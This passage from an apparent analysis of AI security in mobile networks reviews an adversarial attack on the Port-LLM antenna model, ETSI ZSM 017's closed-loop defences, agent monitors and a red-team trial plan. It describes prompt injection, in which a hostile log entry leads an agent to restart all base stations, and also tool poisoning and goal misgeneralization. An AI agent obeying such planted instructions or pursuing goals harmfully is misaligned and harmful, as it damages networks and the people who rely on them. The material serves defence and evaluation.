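Son and colleagues tested their defence on a model that controls a fluid antenna, which can move between positions, called ports, inside a phone. When the user moves and reception changes, switching ports may keep the signal steady. *Port-LLM* (2025) describes a language model, fine-tuned with LoRA, that predicts which port to use. Its designers evaluated it in simulation.

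In the experiment, the attacker alters the channel measurements that the model receives. The attacker can see the model's loss, which measures its error, and uses it to find the small input changes that do the most damage.

After training settled, the normal model picked the right port about 95 percent of the time. The attacked model kept up at first but fell steadily further behind from the second attack phase onward, as the attacker learned. With the defence, training took longer to settle, but accuracy stayed stable afterward.

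The experiment shows that small changes to the input can mislead this model, but it is weaker evidence that the defence works. Son and colleagues give no figure for the floor or for the extra computation. They compared the defended model with the normal one but not with simpler defences, such as training on disturbed examples from the start. The attacker used only one family of methods, which the defence had been trained against.

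The coordinator needs to know the model's accuracy, which would also be hard to measure in a live network because nobody knows the right port without trying the others.

The test also shows why a security definition should include the weights. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model can calculate its loss, which an attacker with only an antenna cannot see.

The defence may be too demanding to run at the network edge, where it is needed. Son and colleagues acknowledge that continuous training, large simulations and constant updates can quickly exceed what edge devices can handle, especially under tight limits on delay and power.

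### ETSI's three mechanisms for automated networks

Mobile operators already run parts of their networks with closed loops, which are automatic control systems that collect measurements, analyse them, select a response and carry it out. For example, a loop might detect a failing link and reroute traffic around it. *Closed-Loop Automation Security aspects* (2026), published by the European standards body ETSI, examines how attackers could abuse such loops. It is better known by its number, ZSM 017, in which ZSM stands for "zero-touch network and service management".

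Some of the attacks need very little access. An attacker can report a fault that doesn't exist and make a loop assign more and more equipment to it until too little is left for real users. Changing one word in an instruction, from "high" to "low" security, can leave part of the network behind a single firewall instead of a firewall and two inspection systems.

Trust management, one of three mechanisms ETSI proposes, gives each loop a score based on evidence such as security logs, alerts and delays. In ETSI's example, a loop with three alerts in 24 hours, delays of 200 milliseconds and a known software flaw scores 40 out of 100. Another, with no breaches, delays of 50 milliseconds and 95 percent uptime, scores 90. A supervising loop isolates the first loop and hands its traffic routing to the second. The isolated loop can fix the flaw and request a new score.

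These numbers are only illustrations, since 95 percent uptime means 36 hours offline in a 30-day month. The score also depends on logs that an intruder may have altered, a threat ETSI lists. Someone who quietly copies a model causes no alerts or delays, so the theft would not lower the score.

Under access control, each loop has to prove its identity and receives only the permissions its role requires. Permissions for a task expire when the task ends. The system logs every attempt and can quarantine a loop that breaks the rules.

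Security exposure determines which of a loop's functions other loops can see. One example rule reveals the list of network equipment only to loops with a trust score above 80, and only when there is no ongoing security incident. If a loop's score drops during a session, the system can end the session.

For the example assistant, access control is the most useful of these mechanisms. The operator's loops may restart the assistant's edge servers, move its virtual machines or change firewall rules. The owner could ask the operator to prevent any loop from widening the list of four permitted destinations without the owner's approval, and to share the log of every attempt.

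The threats ETSI lists include theft of the AI models that the operator's own loops use. The countermeasures it gives are code obfuscation, encryption and access control. None of these protects weights in memory while a model runs.

### Applying the mechanisms to AI agents

An AI agent that runs a network is a closed loop in which a language model analyses and decides. In *Operator-Controlled 6G*, Soldani (2026), who works for the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, interprets ETSI's mechanisms as a zero-trust design for such agents. In this interpretation, every action by an agent requires a verified identity, a current permission and a signed record, wherever in the network the agent runs.

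Soldani's reading departs from ETSI's text in places. For example, Soldani describes security exposure as an interface through which operators and regulators can inspect a loop's security, whereas ETSI uses the term for controlling which functions a loop reveals to others. Two operators could therefore both claim to have security exposure but have built different things.

The mechanisms also do not cover the attacks most specific to language models. For example, an agent with permission to restart base stations could read a log entry containing a hidden instruction to restart them all. The agent's identity would be genuine, its permission would be valid, and the system would log the restart. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, note that ZSM 017 does not cover this kind of attack, known as prompt injection. It also omits tool poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the interfaces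 an agent uses, and goal misgeneralization, in which an agent pursues its objective in a harmful way.

They would add four measures before any agent goes live: attacking it in tests, checking each command against a list of permitted ones, running its tools in isolation, and keeping logs that nobody can change. A list of permitted commands would not stop the restart in the example unless it also limited how many stations an agent may restart at once.

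Evidence from real networks is still limited. Rakuten Mobile uses agents to diagnose and repair faults in its radio network, but Soldani and colleagues do not describe either of their two examples as a controlled experiment or an independent audit. They leave the security of their complete platform to future work.

Other proposals add more AI. *AI Agent Communications in AI-Native 6G Network* (2026) suggests placing small language models at the edge to watch every agent and instantly cut off any that behave oddly. If such a monitor checked 1,000 agents once a minute and raised a false alarm in 0.1 percent of checks, it would wrongly cut off agents 1,440 times a day. It would also use computing power at the edge, and an attacker could try to mislead it. In *If you cannot trust the agent you cannot scale autonomy*, the telecom industry association TM Forum describes its own simpler trial, which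 verifies agents' identities, limits their permissions and keeps evidence of critical actions.

### What an operator can claim about ZSM 017

ZSM 017 is a Group Report, a study rather than a specification that a network can comply with. It appeared in January 2026 and represents the views of the members of one ETSI group. ETSI plans to reassess the capabilities listed in the report. Some may enter a specification such as *ZSM security aspects* (2024), while others may be changed or removed if they prove duplicated or invalid. Soldani's paper calls ZSM 017 a standard in one place, but Soldani's later paper with Nahi and colleagues correctly describes it as a Group Report.

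In mid-November, ETSI's *Work Item Plan* (2026) listed two specifications on agents as final drafts, due for publication on 18 December. One covers how to evaluate agents that manage networks, and the other covers an agent for exposing network capabilities.

An operator that advertises "ZSM 017 compliance" can therefore mean only that its design follows some of the report's ideas. The assistant's owner should ask which of the listed capabilities the operator has built and who has tested them.

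### A checklist for any such proposal

Five questions help to separate a tested defence from a diagram:

1. Who is the attacker? The proposal should name what the attacker can reach and what they know. "Malicious nodes" is too vague.
2. Has anyone attacked the defence itself? The testers should know how it works and change their method when it fails, as the attackers of ArrowCloak did.
3. What does it cost on edge hardware? The figures should come from a machine like those at the site, under a realistic load, and cover delay and memory as well as energy.
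4. Does it protect the weights? A full answer covers the stored file, the model in memory and imitation by queries.
5. What evidence goes beyond simulation? A trial with real radio equipment counts, and so does a record from a live network that includes the failures.

| Question | Du and colleagues | Son and colleagues | ETSI's ZSM 017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named attacker | Partly. Uploads altered images, but what they know about the filter is unclear | Yes in the Port-LLM test, only in outline for the whole network | Partly. Threats at each stage, without the attacker's skills or budget |
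| Adaptive test | No | Partly. The attacker learns, but within one family of methods | No test |
| Cost on edge hardware | Assumed energy figures | No figures, and a warning that it may be too much | No figures |
| Protection of the weights | No | No | Partly. Nothing for a model in use |
| Evidence beyond simulation | No | No | No |

The questions are not impossibly strict. *TZ-LLM* would do well on most of them, because it covers one machine instead of a network.

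Despite its poor score, ZSM 017 gives the assistant's owner a useful list of permissions to negotiate. But none of the three designs justifies dropping the TEE, the owner's key server or the limits on queries.

Before signing a contract, the owner can ask for a trial at one edge site. A test team would receive the credentials of one of the operator's loops and try to open a new outgoing connection, start an unapproved version of the serving software and read the model from memory. The firewall, the key server and the TEE should stop these attempts. The team should then repeat them with an agent that has read a hostile log entry, because every identity check will then pass.
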